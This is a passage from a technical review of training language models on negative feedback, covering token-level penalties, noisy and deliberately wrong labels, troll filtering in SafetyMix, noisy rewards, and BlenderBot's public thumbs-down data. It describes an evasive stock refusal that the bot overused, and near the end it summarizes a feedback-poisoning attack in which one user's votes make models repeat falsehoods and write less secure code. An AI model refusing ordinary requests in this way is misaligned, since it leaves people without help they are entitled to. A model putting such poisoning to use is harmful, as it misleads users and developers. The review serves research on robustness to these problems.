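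On GPT-2, SALT's word overlap was 39.4, compared with 37.9 for the better of two DPO versions. DPO on an edited pair is already fairly selective, because it uses the difference between the two summaries' log-probabilities, so words before the first edit cancel, as they do in Click. *Projected Distillation* (2026) measured a similar difference between original and edited answers and found that 94% to 95% of its size came from the changed passages. The rest came from shared words after an edit, which follow different text. It is therefore doubtful that DPO does worse because it penalizes the entire rejected summary, most of which is fine, as Yao and colleagues suggest. SALT's lead may instead come from combining the penalty with ordinary training on the edited summary.

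Small edits can also improve DPO. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people marked the passages they disliked and explained why. The model rewrote these passages one at a time, and each rewrite produced a pair of replies that differed only in that passage. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary preferences or complete rewrites.

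### Skipping mistakes or penalizing them

A developer who knows which words are wrong could leave them out of training. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) tested whether penalizing those words helps more. They used about 59,000 machine translations in which professional translators had marked each error and its severity. Errors made up 11% of the tokens in the English–German translations and 14% in the Chinese–English ones.

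Even within a marked error, some tokens are innocent. Suppose a translation has "a blessing in disguise" where it should have "a blessing in adversity", and the model splits "disguise" into "dis" and "guise". After "a blessing in dis", the right continuation really is "guise". Zhang and colleagues therefore apply unlikelihood to the marked passage as a whole:

$$L = -w \log(1 - P)$$

where P is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and w is the severity (5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation). The push on a token with probability p is then

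$$-w\,\frac{P}{1-P}\,(1-p)$$

If "dis" has a probability of 0.40 and "guise" 0.99, and w is 1, the pushes are −0.39 and −0.007. Ordinary unlikelihood would give −0.40 and −0.99, so this change barely penalizes "guise", the token that was not at fault. But P shrinks quickly as a passage gets longer. For four tokens with a probability of 0.30 each, the push on each is only −0.006, compared with −0.30 from ordinary unlikelihood. Long errors therefore get hardly any penalty unless the model gives their tokens high probabilities.

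The table shows the effect of adding one change at a time. MetricX and COMET are automatic measures of translation quality. Lower scores are better for MetricX, and higher scores are better for COMET.

| Training | German, MetricX | German, COMET | Chinese, MetricX | Chinese, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 0.429 | 4.94 | 0.066 |
| All words | 3.57 | 0.481 | 4.25 | 0.255 |
| Skip the errors | 3.49 | 0.487 | 4.12 | 0.283 |
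| Penalize the errors | 3.33 | 0.495 | 4.09 | 0.284 |
| Also skip everything after the first error | 2.94 | 0.507 | 4.09 | 0.277 |

Penalizing errors was significantly better than skipping them for German, but not for Chinese. Skipping the words after the first error, such as "aspirin" in the medical example, helped German more than the penalty did but had no clear benefit for Chinese. MetricX was trained on the same translators' marks, which could favour these methods, but COMET was not and gave mostly similar results. Nobody rated the final translations by hand.

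Zhang and colleagues also compared the method with penalizing every word of any translation that contained an error. For this test they added human reference translations to the training data. On German, penalizing whole translations was no better than ordinary training on every translation, flawed or not, with both scoring 3.16 on MetricX. Discarding the flawed translations did better, at 2.95, and penalizing only the errors did slightly better still, at 2.88. On Chinese, ordinary training on everything scored 4.09, and the other three methods scored between 3.97 and 4.00.

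The difference was larger for computer code. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) trained models on 1,268 pairs of programs from before and after a security fix, such as lengthening an encryption key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits. About 9% of the tokens differed. The method applies the ordinary training loss to the tokens the fix added, the unlikelihood loss to the tokens it removed, and neither to the tokens both versions share.

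| Training | StarCoder-1B, secure programs | StarCoder-1B, problems solved | Phi-2, secure programs | Phi-2, problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security training | 62.9% | 20.4% | 69.9% | 48.3% |
| Every token, with penalty | 79.9% | 20.1% | 80.3% | 47.1% |
| Changed tokens, no penalty | 87.0% | 19.3% | 79.0% | 46.7% |
| Changed tokens, with penalty | 92.1% | 19.4% | 90.9% | 46.1% |

Restricting training to the changed tokens raised the share of secure programs by 11 to 12 percentage points, and the penalty added 5 points on one model and 12 on the other. The automatic program checker that judged security had also selected many of the training pairs, so the models may have learned to write some insecure code that it misses.

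The models' ability to solve programming problems barely changed, even when training penalized every token of the insecure programs. Models trained this way solved slightly more problems than those penalized only on selected tokens, the opposite of what we would expect if selecting tokens had prevented over-suppression. The models also trained on 5 to 12 times as many ordinary examples, which probably protected their general skills. In this experiment, selecting tokens made the correction more effective but did not visibly reduce side effects.

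### When the wrong words are picked

Penalizing a harmless word by mistake causes the same over-suppression as a reply-level flag, but for fewer words. Missing a faulty word can be worse, because CUT and SALT apply ordinary training to the words they miss, which makes the mistake more likely. A reply-level flag at least penalizes every word of the mistake.

CUT's test cannot catch a mistake to which the model gives a very high probability. A probability can't exceed 1, so with λ at 1.1, no word with a probability above 0.91 under the false praise can count as faulty. Training then raises the probability of such a mistake slightly, when it should lower it. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem with comparing probabilities by their ratio. In its example, feedback raises the right word from 95% to 98% and a wrong one from 1% to 1.2%. The wrong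 word has the larger ratio, although the feedback clearly supports the right one. The paper instead divides each rise by the distance left to 100%, which gives 0.6 for the right word and 0.002 for the wrong one.

Wrong numbers may be particularly hard to catch. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) ran 400 solutions to reasoning problems through a model under contrasting prompts. The tokens whose probabilities hardly changed were mostly digits, arithmetic signs and variables, which are often the tokens at fault in a wrong calculation. A critique that names the wrong number might work better than these prompts, which gave less specific feedback.

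Another approach is to limit the harm when an acceptable word is penalized by mistake. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the model's predictions with and without a prompt that encourages mistakes, and filters out words that the prompt doesn't affect. Its penalty on the remaining words is strongest at low and medium probabilities. If an ordinary word gets past the filter, it therefore receives a weaker penalty when the model is confident in it, whereas unlikelihood would penalize it most strongly.

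The feedback may be poor. Xu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model to write critiques in place of GPT-4. When it was trained on 5,000 examples, its critiques raised the chat model's win rate by 4.2 points, but with 3,000 they had little effect. The researchers found that such critique models often misjudge answers, which makes CUT penalize good words and reward bad ones. One version wrote that the answer 100 was incorrect and should be 100. Even accurate feedback may be unsuitable. CUT did badly with an existing set of GPT-4 comments that mostly praised the answers, and improved when GPT-4 wrote new comments that focused on mistakes in the same answers.

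Marking exact words seems to be harder still. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, mark errors in translations that professionals had also marked. Only 14% of the characters it marked were in passages the professionals considered wrong, and it marked 29% of the characters in those passages. Newer models are probably better at this, but a developer would need to check their accuracy before training on their marks.

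Edits have a different problem, because people also change text that isn't wrong. Yao and colleagues say they couldn't tell corrections of errors from matters of taste. Heavy rewriting also makes the original and edited texts harder to align. To test SALT without new edits, they treated independently written reference summaries as corrections, which marked 46% of the words as changed. They then ignored isolated mismatches, which were often punctuation or plurals, and discarded the pairs that differed most. This cut the share of changed words to 19% but removed a fifth of the data. With this filter, training on the model's own summaries raised word overlap from 36.1 to 37.4, while further ordinary training on the references lowered it to 35.8. The penalty apparently still worked when some words were badly chosen, but Yao and colleagues didn't report results without the filter.

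## Experiments with deliberately wrong flags

The experiments so far mostly treat flags as correct, and Adolphs and colleagues assume that nobody labels in bad faith. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that deliberately corrupts flags and then trains a dialogue model on them with unlikelihood, CRINGE or Director. The available evidence comes from the methods' formulas, a benchmark that trains a classifier on corrupted labels, and newer work on other ways of training language models.

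### What the formulas predict

Suppose that many labelled replies contain the same token in the same context, and that a share q of their labels is "good". A good label pushes the token's logit up by 1 − p, and a flag pushes it down by alpha times p. The average push is

$$q(1-p) - \alpha(1-q)\,p$$

It is 0 when

$$p = \frac{q}{q + \alpha(1-q)}$$

which is where cross-entropy plus unlikelihood settles. Director's classifier score settles at q.

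If 40% of labels are wrong, a bad token is labeled good 40% of the time and a good token is labeled good 60% of the time. The table shows the result for several error rates, and its last two columns give the factor by which Director lowers the bad token's probability relative to the good token's.

| Wrong labels | Bad / good token, alpha = 1 | Bad / good token, alpha = 5 | Director, gamma = 1 | Director, gamma = 5 |
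|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.02 / 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| 20% | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.05 / 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 40% | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.12 / 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.17 / 0.17 | 1 | 1 |

With 40% of labels wrong, raising alpha from 1 to 5 cuts the bad token's probability from 0.40 to 0.12 and the good token's from 0.60 to 0.23. If both tokens compete for the same position, the remaining 65% of the probability goes to words nobody labelled. A larger alpha doesn't solve this, because the bad token's probability is always at least 0.44 times the good token's. CRINGE does slightly better on this ratio. With alpha at 1 and k = 5, it would leave the bad token at 0.19 and the good one at 0.46, if five other words share the rest equally.

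Director has no such limit, since a higher gamma always widens the gap between the two tokens. But a higher gamma also widens gaps that arise by chance. If each token has only ten labels, the bad token will have more good labels than the good token about 13% of the time. If the bad token has six good labels and the good token has four, a gamma of 1 favours the bad token by 1.5 to 1, and a gamma of 5 favours it by 7.6 to 1.

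These results depend on several simplifying assumptions:

- Wrong labels occur at random and equally often for good and bad tokens.
- Each token is either good or bad in its context, and has enough labels for chance to average out.
- The model learns each context separately and trains until the pushes cancel.
- Director's language-model layer gives the two tokens the same probability.

The assumption that errors are random is probably the least realistic. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for assuming the same error rate for all examples, and estimates each example's rate from its features. *WildReward* (2026), which extracts feedback from real conversations, notes that users often respond negatively when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. If everyone who makes such a request flags the refusal, then q is close to 0 for the words of the refusal, and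 collecting more flags only makes the wrong result more certain.

### The SafetyMix benchmark

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built SafetyMix, a benchmark that measures how much damage trolls do and how well a program can filter them out. It trains a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. It doesn't train a dialogue model, and its simulated users label their own messages, not a chatbot's replies. It is still relevant because Director and the second round of CRINGE both rely on a classifier trained on people's labels.

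The messages come from a pool of 30,000 that crowdworkers had written for earlier research. Half are ordinary, and half are deliberately difficult, such as insults without any rude words. Ju and colleagues assigned these messages to seven kinds of user:

- **Helpers** write ordinary messages and label them correctly.
- **Trolls** write ordinary messages and flip 80% of the labels.
- **Master trolls** do the same with difficult messages.
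- **Lazy trolls** write ordinary messages and label 80% of them at random.
- **Safe trolls** mark everything as safe.
- **Unsafe trolls** mark everything as unsafe.
- **Gaslight trolls** submit only difficult unsafe messages and mark them all as safe.

Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user, and half the users were trolls, all of the same kind. The researchers trained a classifier with 128 million parameters on each set and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The error rate gives equal weight to safe and unsafe messages, so random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

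When half the users flip 80% of their labels, 40% of all labels are wrong. With this mix, the classifier's error rate rose to 31%, from 4% with helpers alone. In principle, a classifier could still learn the right answers because 60% of the labels are correct, but 200 messages provide little data to average out the errors. Ju and colleagues chose this size to make the task difficult, so the error rate might rise less with a larger dataset and the same share of wrong labels.

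### Filtering out the trolls

Most of the filters look for labels that disagree with a classifier's predictions. The classifier must not have trained on the label it is checking, because it could have memorized the mistake. The procedure therefore uses cross-validation:

1. Split the training messages into several parts.
2. For each part, train a classifier on the other parts and have it predict the labels of the part left out.
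3. Remove or flip each label that disagrees with the prediction.
4. Train the final classifier on the corrected data.

This method evaluates each message separately. A user-level filter also uses the person's other labels, since someone who mislabels one message will probably mislabel others. The simplest version removes every message from users whose labels differ from the predictions too often. A combined version first removes the worst users, then removes suspicious messages from everyone else.

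A third version gives each message a score:

$$\text{score} = w f + (1-w)\,g$$

Here f is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the user's other messages, and w sets the balance between them. Suppose that w is 0.5 and that two users each label a message, with an f of 0.6 for both. If the first user's other labels average 0.9, the score for that user's message is 0.75. If the second user's average 0.2, the score is 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would keep the first user's message and remove the second user's.

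Ju and colleagues also tried soft bootstrapping, which keeps all the data and trains the classifier on a mixture of the users' labels and its own predictions. The table gives the error rates. "Perfect removal" uses the benchmark's record of which users are trolls and which labels are wrong.

| Method | Helpers only | Troll | Master troll | Safe troll | Unsafe troll | Lazy troll | Gaslight troll |
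|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 29% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 21% |
| Flip labels | 6% | 23% | 20% | 18% | 17% | 11% | 29% |
| Remove messages | 5% | 19% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% | 28% | 16% | 19% | 19% | 21% |
| Remove users | 6% | 23% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove users and messages | 5% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
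| User-level score | 4% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 21% | 9% | 30% |

Removing both users and messages worked best against most kinds of troll and cut the error rate against ordinary trolls from 31% to 12%. User-level information also helped identify poor messages in real conversations with BlenderBot 3. But when there were no trolls, most filters slightly raised the error rate because they removed or changed some correct labels.

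The filters are not very precise. The paper reports what share of the wrong labels each filter caught and what share of the labels it removed were wrong. If these shares refer to mislabelled messages, we can use them to estimate how much data each filter left when 40% of the labels were wrong.

| Filter, against ordinary trolls | Wrong labels caught | Removed labels that were wrong | Data left | Labels still wrong | Error rate |
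|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | 40% | 31% |
| Messages | 68% | 57% | 52% | 24% | 19% |
| Users | 69% | 67% | 59% | 21% | 23% |
| Users and messages | 83% | 54% | 39% | 18% | 12% |
| User-level score | 95% | 52% | 27% | 7% | 15% |

The best filter discarded about three fifths of the messages, and nearly half of the discarded messages had correct labels. Filtering by the user-level score left the cleanest data but only about 54 messages, which may be why it had a higher error rate than the combined filter.

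The estimates also suggest why flipping labels worked less well than removing them. Only an estimated 57% of the suspicious labels were wrong, so flipping would correct only slightly more labels than it spoiled. It would leave about 33% of labels wrong, compared with 24% after removal. Flipping works better when more of the suspicious labels are wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 20% to 25% of people's preferences that a model disagreed with in two public datasets. Language models trained with DPO on the datasets with flipped preferences improved more than those trained on the originals.

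### When most of the unsafe messages are marked safe

No filter helped against gaslight trolls. The error rate was 21% without a filter and between 28% and 38% with the methods that removed or flipped labels. Soft bootstrapping matched the unfiltered result.

The proportions probably explain much of this. If half of the helpers' messages are unsafe, then a quarter of all messages are unsafe and correctly labelled, and half are unsafe but marked safe by gaslight trolls. Two thirds of the unsafe messages therefore have the wrong label, so the classifier used for checking learns mostly wrong labels for unsafe messages. When it disagrees with a label, the label may well be a helper's correct flag. The filter for single messages caught only 12% of the wrong labels, and 71% of the labels it removed were correct.

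Ju and colleagues also point out that the training data contain no difficult unsafe messages with correct labels, so the classifier has no correct examples of them to learn from. Neither explanation accounts for the result of the filter that removed whole users, and Ju and colleagues don't offer another. That filter had the highest error rate in the table, even though it removed only gaslight trolls' messages and caught 63% of them.

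A dialogue model trained on deliberately wrong flags could learn to write abusive replies. A filter that removed correct flags would make this worse, because training would then penalize fewer bad replies.

### Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

The closest experiments with text-generating models come from mathematics and programming, where a program marks each answer right or wrong. A common training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to a problem and then compares their rewards:

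$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

An answer's reward r is 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely, so it uses rejected answers much as the dialogue methods use flagged replies.

Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes eight answers and two are correct. Each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the checker mistakenly accepts one wrong answer, all three accepted answers get +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, so training makes that wrong answer more likely instead of less likely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such checkers, concludes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

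*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems, deliberately accepting 10% of wrong answers and rejecting 20% of right ones when assigning rewards. Two methods that corrected for the known error rates did better than uncorrected training, and their average scores on six mathematics tests were close to those from training with clean rewards.

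One of these methods replaces the reward r with

$$\frac{r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

where ρ₀ is the share of wrong answers accepted and ρ₁ the share of right answers rejected. The same formula can correct the share of good labels, q, in the earlier example. If both error rates are 40%, it turns 0.4 into 0 and 0.6 into 1, which are the values that perfect labels would have given. However, dividing by 0.2 also makes chance variation five times as large, so a developer would need many more labels.

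A developer also needs to know the error rates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates them from a small set of examples and assumes that they add up to less than 1, because otherwise the rewards would not favor better replies on average. The gaslight data could meet this condition. In the example above, two thirds of unsafe messages are marked safe but no safe message is marked unsafe, so a flag is strong evidence that a message is unsafe. A correction might work better than a filter there, although nobody seems to have tried it.

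Findings differ on how well GRPO tolerates errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model improved at mathematics even though up to 40% of the rewards were flipped at random. But it disputes another result that suggested tolerance to errors, because the supposedly wrong data in that experiment included correct annotations. It also found that two more advanced versions of GRPO did no better than the basic one on data that really were wrong. Random errors partly cancel out over many answers, whereas a wrong answer key gives the same wrong reward every time, which may explain some of the disagreement.

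All these models generate new answers throughout training, so they can make the same kind of mistake many times and receive different rewards for it. A fixed dataset of replies marked thumbs-down may contain each reply only once.

### Flipped preferences

Other experiments corrupt preferences between two replies, which DPO uses for training. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a share η of the preferences is flipped, DPO's best solution favours the better reply with a strength of 1 − η instead of 1. Similarly, Director's classifier score for a good token settles at 0.6 when 40% of labels are wrong.

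They also explain why wrong labels can have a disproportionate effect. DPO pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks the opposite way from the label, and mislabelled pairs are often among them. If Δ measures how strongly the model favours the reply labelled as better, the push is 1 minus the sigmoid of Δ. Their alternative uses the loss

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

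which has little effect when the model strongly disagrees with the label. If Δ is −5 and η is 0.4, ordinary DPO gives a push of 0.99 and the new loss only 0.003.

Unlikelihood and CRINGE have a similar weakness, since both push hard against a wrongly flagged token if the model gives it a high probability. Ignoring flags on high-probability tokens would protect good tokens but also some of the worst ones, because a chatbot's own bad replies consist largely of words it gave a high probability.

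*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes a more cautious approach and gives suspicious pairs less weight. With 10%, 20% and 30% of the preferences flipped, its models won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons with an ordinary DPO model trained on clean labels. The slight rise is probably chance, since more wrong labels presumably don't make a model better. At most half of the pairs the method marked as suspicious had actually been flipped, which is a good reason to reduce their weight instead of reversing them.

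### Estimating whom to trust

The idea of judging a label by the person's other labels has also worked in training language models. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate each annotator's reliability, η (here the share of labels that are correct), while training the model. If the model gives a probability p to the preference that the annotator chose, the chance that the label is correct is

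$$\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

If p is 0.2, a label from an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 has a 0.69 chance of being correct, while a label from one with a reliability of 0.6 has only a 0.27 chance. The training loss weights the label by this chance and its opposite by the remainder, so in the second case it mostly trains the model toward the opposite label. The annotator's reliability is then updated to the average of these chances over all their labels, and the process repeats.

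In a test with artificial errors, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. Cao and colleagues also trained models on a public dataset with preferences from 227 people, without adding errors. An automatic judge compared the models' replies with reference replies, adjusting for length. Llama-3-8B won 41.1% of these comparisons when trained with the reliability estimates and 36.7% when trained with ordinary DPO. Mistral-7B won 31.8% with the estimates and 28.8% with ordinary DPO.

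The method has the same weakness as the SafetyMix filters. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence, much as the gaslight trolls' labels mislead the classifier that checks them. The method also needs enough labels from each person. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimated reliability on the same dataset with a similar method and found that most of the lowest scores belonged to people who had labelled very few examples. Many users of a public chatbot give feedback only once or twice, which is almost no evidence of how reliable they are.

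A single malicious user may be enough to cause harm. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, 2025) describes an attack that needs only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. The user prompts a model until it produces the desired falsehood by chance, then votes to reinforce it. After training on such votes, models repeated invented facts and false financial news, and wrote less secure code. The attack worked with both DPO and KTO, which can learn from individual replies marked good or bad. It did not reduce the models' general abilities, so a developer who checked only F1 and perplexity would probably not notice it.

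## Thumbs-down feedback from public users

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, partly to collect feedback from people who were using it for their own reasons. When users gave one of the bot's messages a thumbs-down, they could choose from a menu whether it was off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam, or bad for some other reason. The bot then apologized and sometimes asked what it could have done better (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*).

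The released model had learned from the crowdworkers' detailed corrections in FITS but did not yet use Director. Shuster and colleagues expected to add Director once they had enough public data, and to filter that data by judging all of a user's messages together. The successor, BlenderBot 3x, used CRINGE instead. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) points to CRINGE's results in Adolphs and colleagues' tests, although those tests gave little reason to prefer it to Director.

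### Who flags, and how often

Xu and colleagues analysed about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. About 31% of users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at least once, but they marked only about 2% of the bot's replies as good and 2% as bad. Three crowdworkers then judged each reply in a sample by majority vote.

| User's mark | Replies | Crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
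| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down: other | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |

After weighting the four reasons by how often people gave them, we estimate that crowdworkers would have accepted about 49% of the flagged replies. By their standard, a flag raises the chance that a reply is bad from 18% to 51%, which is useful but far from proof. The absence of a flag is almost no evidence that a reply is good, because users flagged only about 6% of the replies that crowdworkers would have rejected. A developer who treated every unflagged reply as good would train the model on more than 400,000 bad replies.

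Shuster and colleagues had reported that crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' thumbs-downs, a much higher rate. Much of the difference probably arises because they counted a reply as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it. If each worker independently dislikes a reply half the time, at least one of the three will dislike it 88% of the time, but a majority will only 50% of the time.

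A flag isn't necessarily wrong when a crowdworker disagrees with it, because the user knows what they were asking for and the crowdworker may not. Some off-topic flags may also have had more to do with the bot's safety system than with its language model, since the bot changed the subject if a classifier judged either the user's message or the bot's planned reply to be unsafe. A user who then complained that the bot was ignoring them would be right, but training on that complaint would discourage the bot from avoiding dangerous subjects. The safety system probably also helps explain why so few flags were for rudeness, since it blocked many rude replies before anyone saw them.

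### Rude users and wrong flags

Users often behaved worse than the bot. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages they checked to be poor. They judged 42% of those poor messages, or about one in eight of all the messages checked, to be rude or inappropriate.

Ju and colleagues used these conversations to test whether a user's other messages help identify a poor one, as they had in SafetyMix. Crowdworkers labelled 527 human messages from 81 conversations. An existing safety classifier scored each message, with no further training on the new data. The researchers compared filtering by that score alone with filtering by a weighted mix of it and the average score of the same user's other messages. The mix identified poor messages more accurately at several weightings.

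This test covers messages that users wrote but had not labelled themselves, so it doesn't show that the filter can find wrong thumbs-downs. A person who insults a chatbot may still flag its replies honestly, and the later data suggest that many do. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was true of 26% of conversations. Crowdworkers accepted 36% of the replies that people in these conversations had flagged as off topic, compared with 39% in ordinary conversations, and 48% of those flagged as nonsensical, compared with 54%. So the flags from adversarial conversations were about as accurate as the others, although the bot also made more mistakes there, which would raise agreement with any flag. Thumbs-ups were less trustworthy in adversarial conversations, where crowdworkers accepted 81% of the replies that people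 liked, compared with 92% in ordinary ones.

Xu and colleagues cleaned the public marks with the SafetyMix filter that removes whole users, then trained a new classifier on the rest. On messages that three crowdworkers had labelled the same way, its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 80.7% without the filter. A classifier trained on about 23,000 crowdworker judgements reached 88.8%, even though there were four times as many public marks. Combining the two sources raised accuracy only to 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworker data because the test labels came from other crowdworkers.

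### What CRINGE added to BlenderBot 3x

Because there were so few flags, Xu and colleagues used them mainly to train a classifier, which could then label every reply in the conversations. They also trained the full version of this classifier on the crowdworkers' judgements and older safety datasets. They first compared several ways of using the data with the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 model.

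| Training data added | Loss on bad replies | Replies the full classifier accepts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Older dialogue datasets | CRINGE | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| All the bot's public replies, good or bad | – | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Replies with a public thumbs-up or thumbs-down | CRINGE | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| All replies, labelled by a classifier trained on public marks | CRINGE | 89.5% | 16.8 |
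| Only replies the full classifier labels good | – | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| All replies, labelled by the full classifier | CRINGE | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round | CRINGE | 94.5% | 17.8 |

(Every row from the third onward also includes the older datasets. F1 compares the replies with ones that members of the research lab wrote.)

Applying CRINGE directly to the public thumbs-downs barely helped, and it lowered F1 by more than a point. But the public marks did contain useful information. A classifier trained on them alone labeled the rest of the data well enough to raise the first score to 89.5%.

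Adding the penalty on bad replies raised the share of accepted replies by only 0.1 points and F1 by 0.8, compared with imitating good replies alone. Most of the improvement in accepted replies therefore came from imitating the bot's better replies. The F1 gain may be real, but F1 has the same weaknesses here as before. Xu and colleagues did not try unlikelihood or Director on these data, and there seems to be no published comparison of the three methods on thumbs-down feedback from public users.

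They then trained the 175-billion-parameter model for three rounds. Crowdworkers judged its replies in 213 harmless conversations that the classifier had not been trained on. The share of good replies rose from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3 to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after successive rounds. The total gain is unlikely to be due to chance, even if each conversation supplied only one reply. But the researchers also changed the labelling between rounds. They added rules against repeated phrases and poor punctuation, and ignored labels with a classifier confidence below 80%. They didn't train a model of this size on good replies alone, so the human evaluation can't show how much CRINGE contributed.

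The public's reactions moved in the same direction. Across 957 conversations, users liked 3.47% of the new model's replies, compared with 2.12% of the old one's, and disliked 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. If the conversations were about as long as the earlier ones and were split evenly between the models, the new model got about 81 thumbs-downs and the old one about 95. That difference could easily be chance, but the rise in thumbs-ups is probably real.

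### Safer replies and evasive ones

General training on good and bad replies did not make the bot safer with hostile users. The next table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model. The safety column covers the most hostile conversations. Each method from the third row down adds to the training in the second row.

| Training | Safe replies | Replies the full classifier accepts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
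| BlenderBot 3 | 64.2% | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE on all replies labelled bad | 59.8% | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| + CRINGE on unsafe replies | 64.8% | 71.3% | 12.3 |
| + imitating one stock reply | 99.4% | 39.7% | 13.8 |
| + imitating varied stock replies | 99.4% | 87.7% | 15.6 |
| + varied stock replies, with CRINGE when they are unnecessary | 99.6% | 90.4% | 17.2 |

Penalizing the bot's unsafe replies often made it incoherent. Xu and colleagues suspect that it had too few examples of what to say about a sensitive subject, since it learns from CRINGE only what to avoid. They then trained it on a stock reply that calls the subject sensitive and suggests talking about something else. When the wording was always the same, the bot learned to use the reply nearly everywhere. Naming the subject and varying the wording helped, but the bot still overused the reply.

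Applying CRINGE to the stock replies themselves whenever they appeared in a harmless conversation largely solved the problem. Here the penalty reduced evasiveness because the training data included the same kind of reply as a good example in one context and a bad example in another.

The safety scores call for some caution because the classifier that produced them also picked out the unsafe replies for training, and a model can easily score well by giving a stock refusal. The crowdworkers who compared the larger models saw only harmless conversations, where the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

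### Complaints in the next message

People who never press a button often complain in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such feedback in two public collections of conversations, WildChat, which contains mostly everyday tasks, and LMSYS, which comes from a site where people compare models. They labelled about 110 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages, most of it negative. Their definition of feedback is much broader than a thumbs-down, since it includes rephrasing a request or asking for missing details.

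They also checked whether people were mostly complaining about refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the sampled replies in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat, and they were about as common before praise as before complaints. Refusals were therefore a minor source of negative feedback, at least with these models, most of which date from 2023. Praise was more of a problem, because the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised a model for doing something harmful that it should have refused to do.

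Training on this feedback had mixed results. Liu and colleagues used KTO to train two 7-billion-parameter models on each collection of conversations separately, towards replies that people had praised and away from those they had complained about. On WildBench, a set of difficult questions from real users, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS and to 24.3 with WildChat. Mistral's rose from −19.0 to −18.8 with LMSYS and to 11.7 with WildChat. GPT-4o-mini had identified the feedback, and on the hand-labelled conversations it missed about 64% of the messages containing feedback, while 39% of those it picked out contained none. These errors make it hard to tell whether the feedback or the method was at fault.

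Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to the requests that had led to complaints, and trained the models to imitate these replies. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen requests. Both versions improved on WildBench, but the models trained on random requests scored slightly higher in all four comparisons. Choosing requests that had led to complaints did not produce better training examples for this test, and the gain came from copying a stronger model.

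In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that automatic evaluation hides the value of complaints. They had two models revise 1,000 real replies, with and without seeing the user's complaint. According to an automatic judge, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, fixed it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it.

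They then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem and asked the judge, without showing it the complaint, which revision was better. It chose the revision made with the complaint in only 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. This suggests that a model could learn from complaints and still score no better on a standard benchmark.

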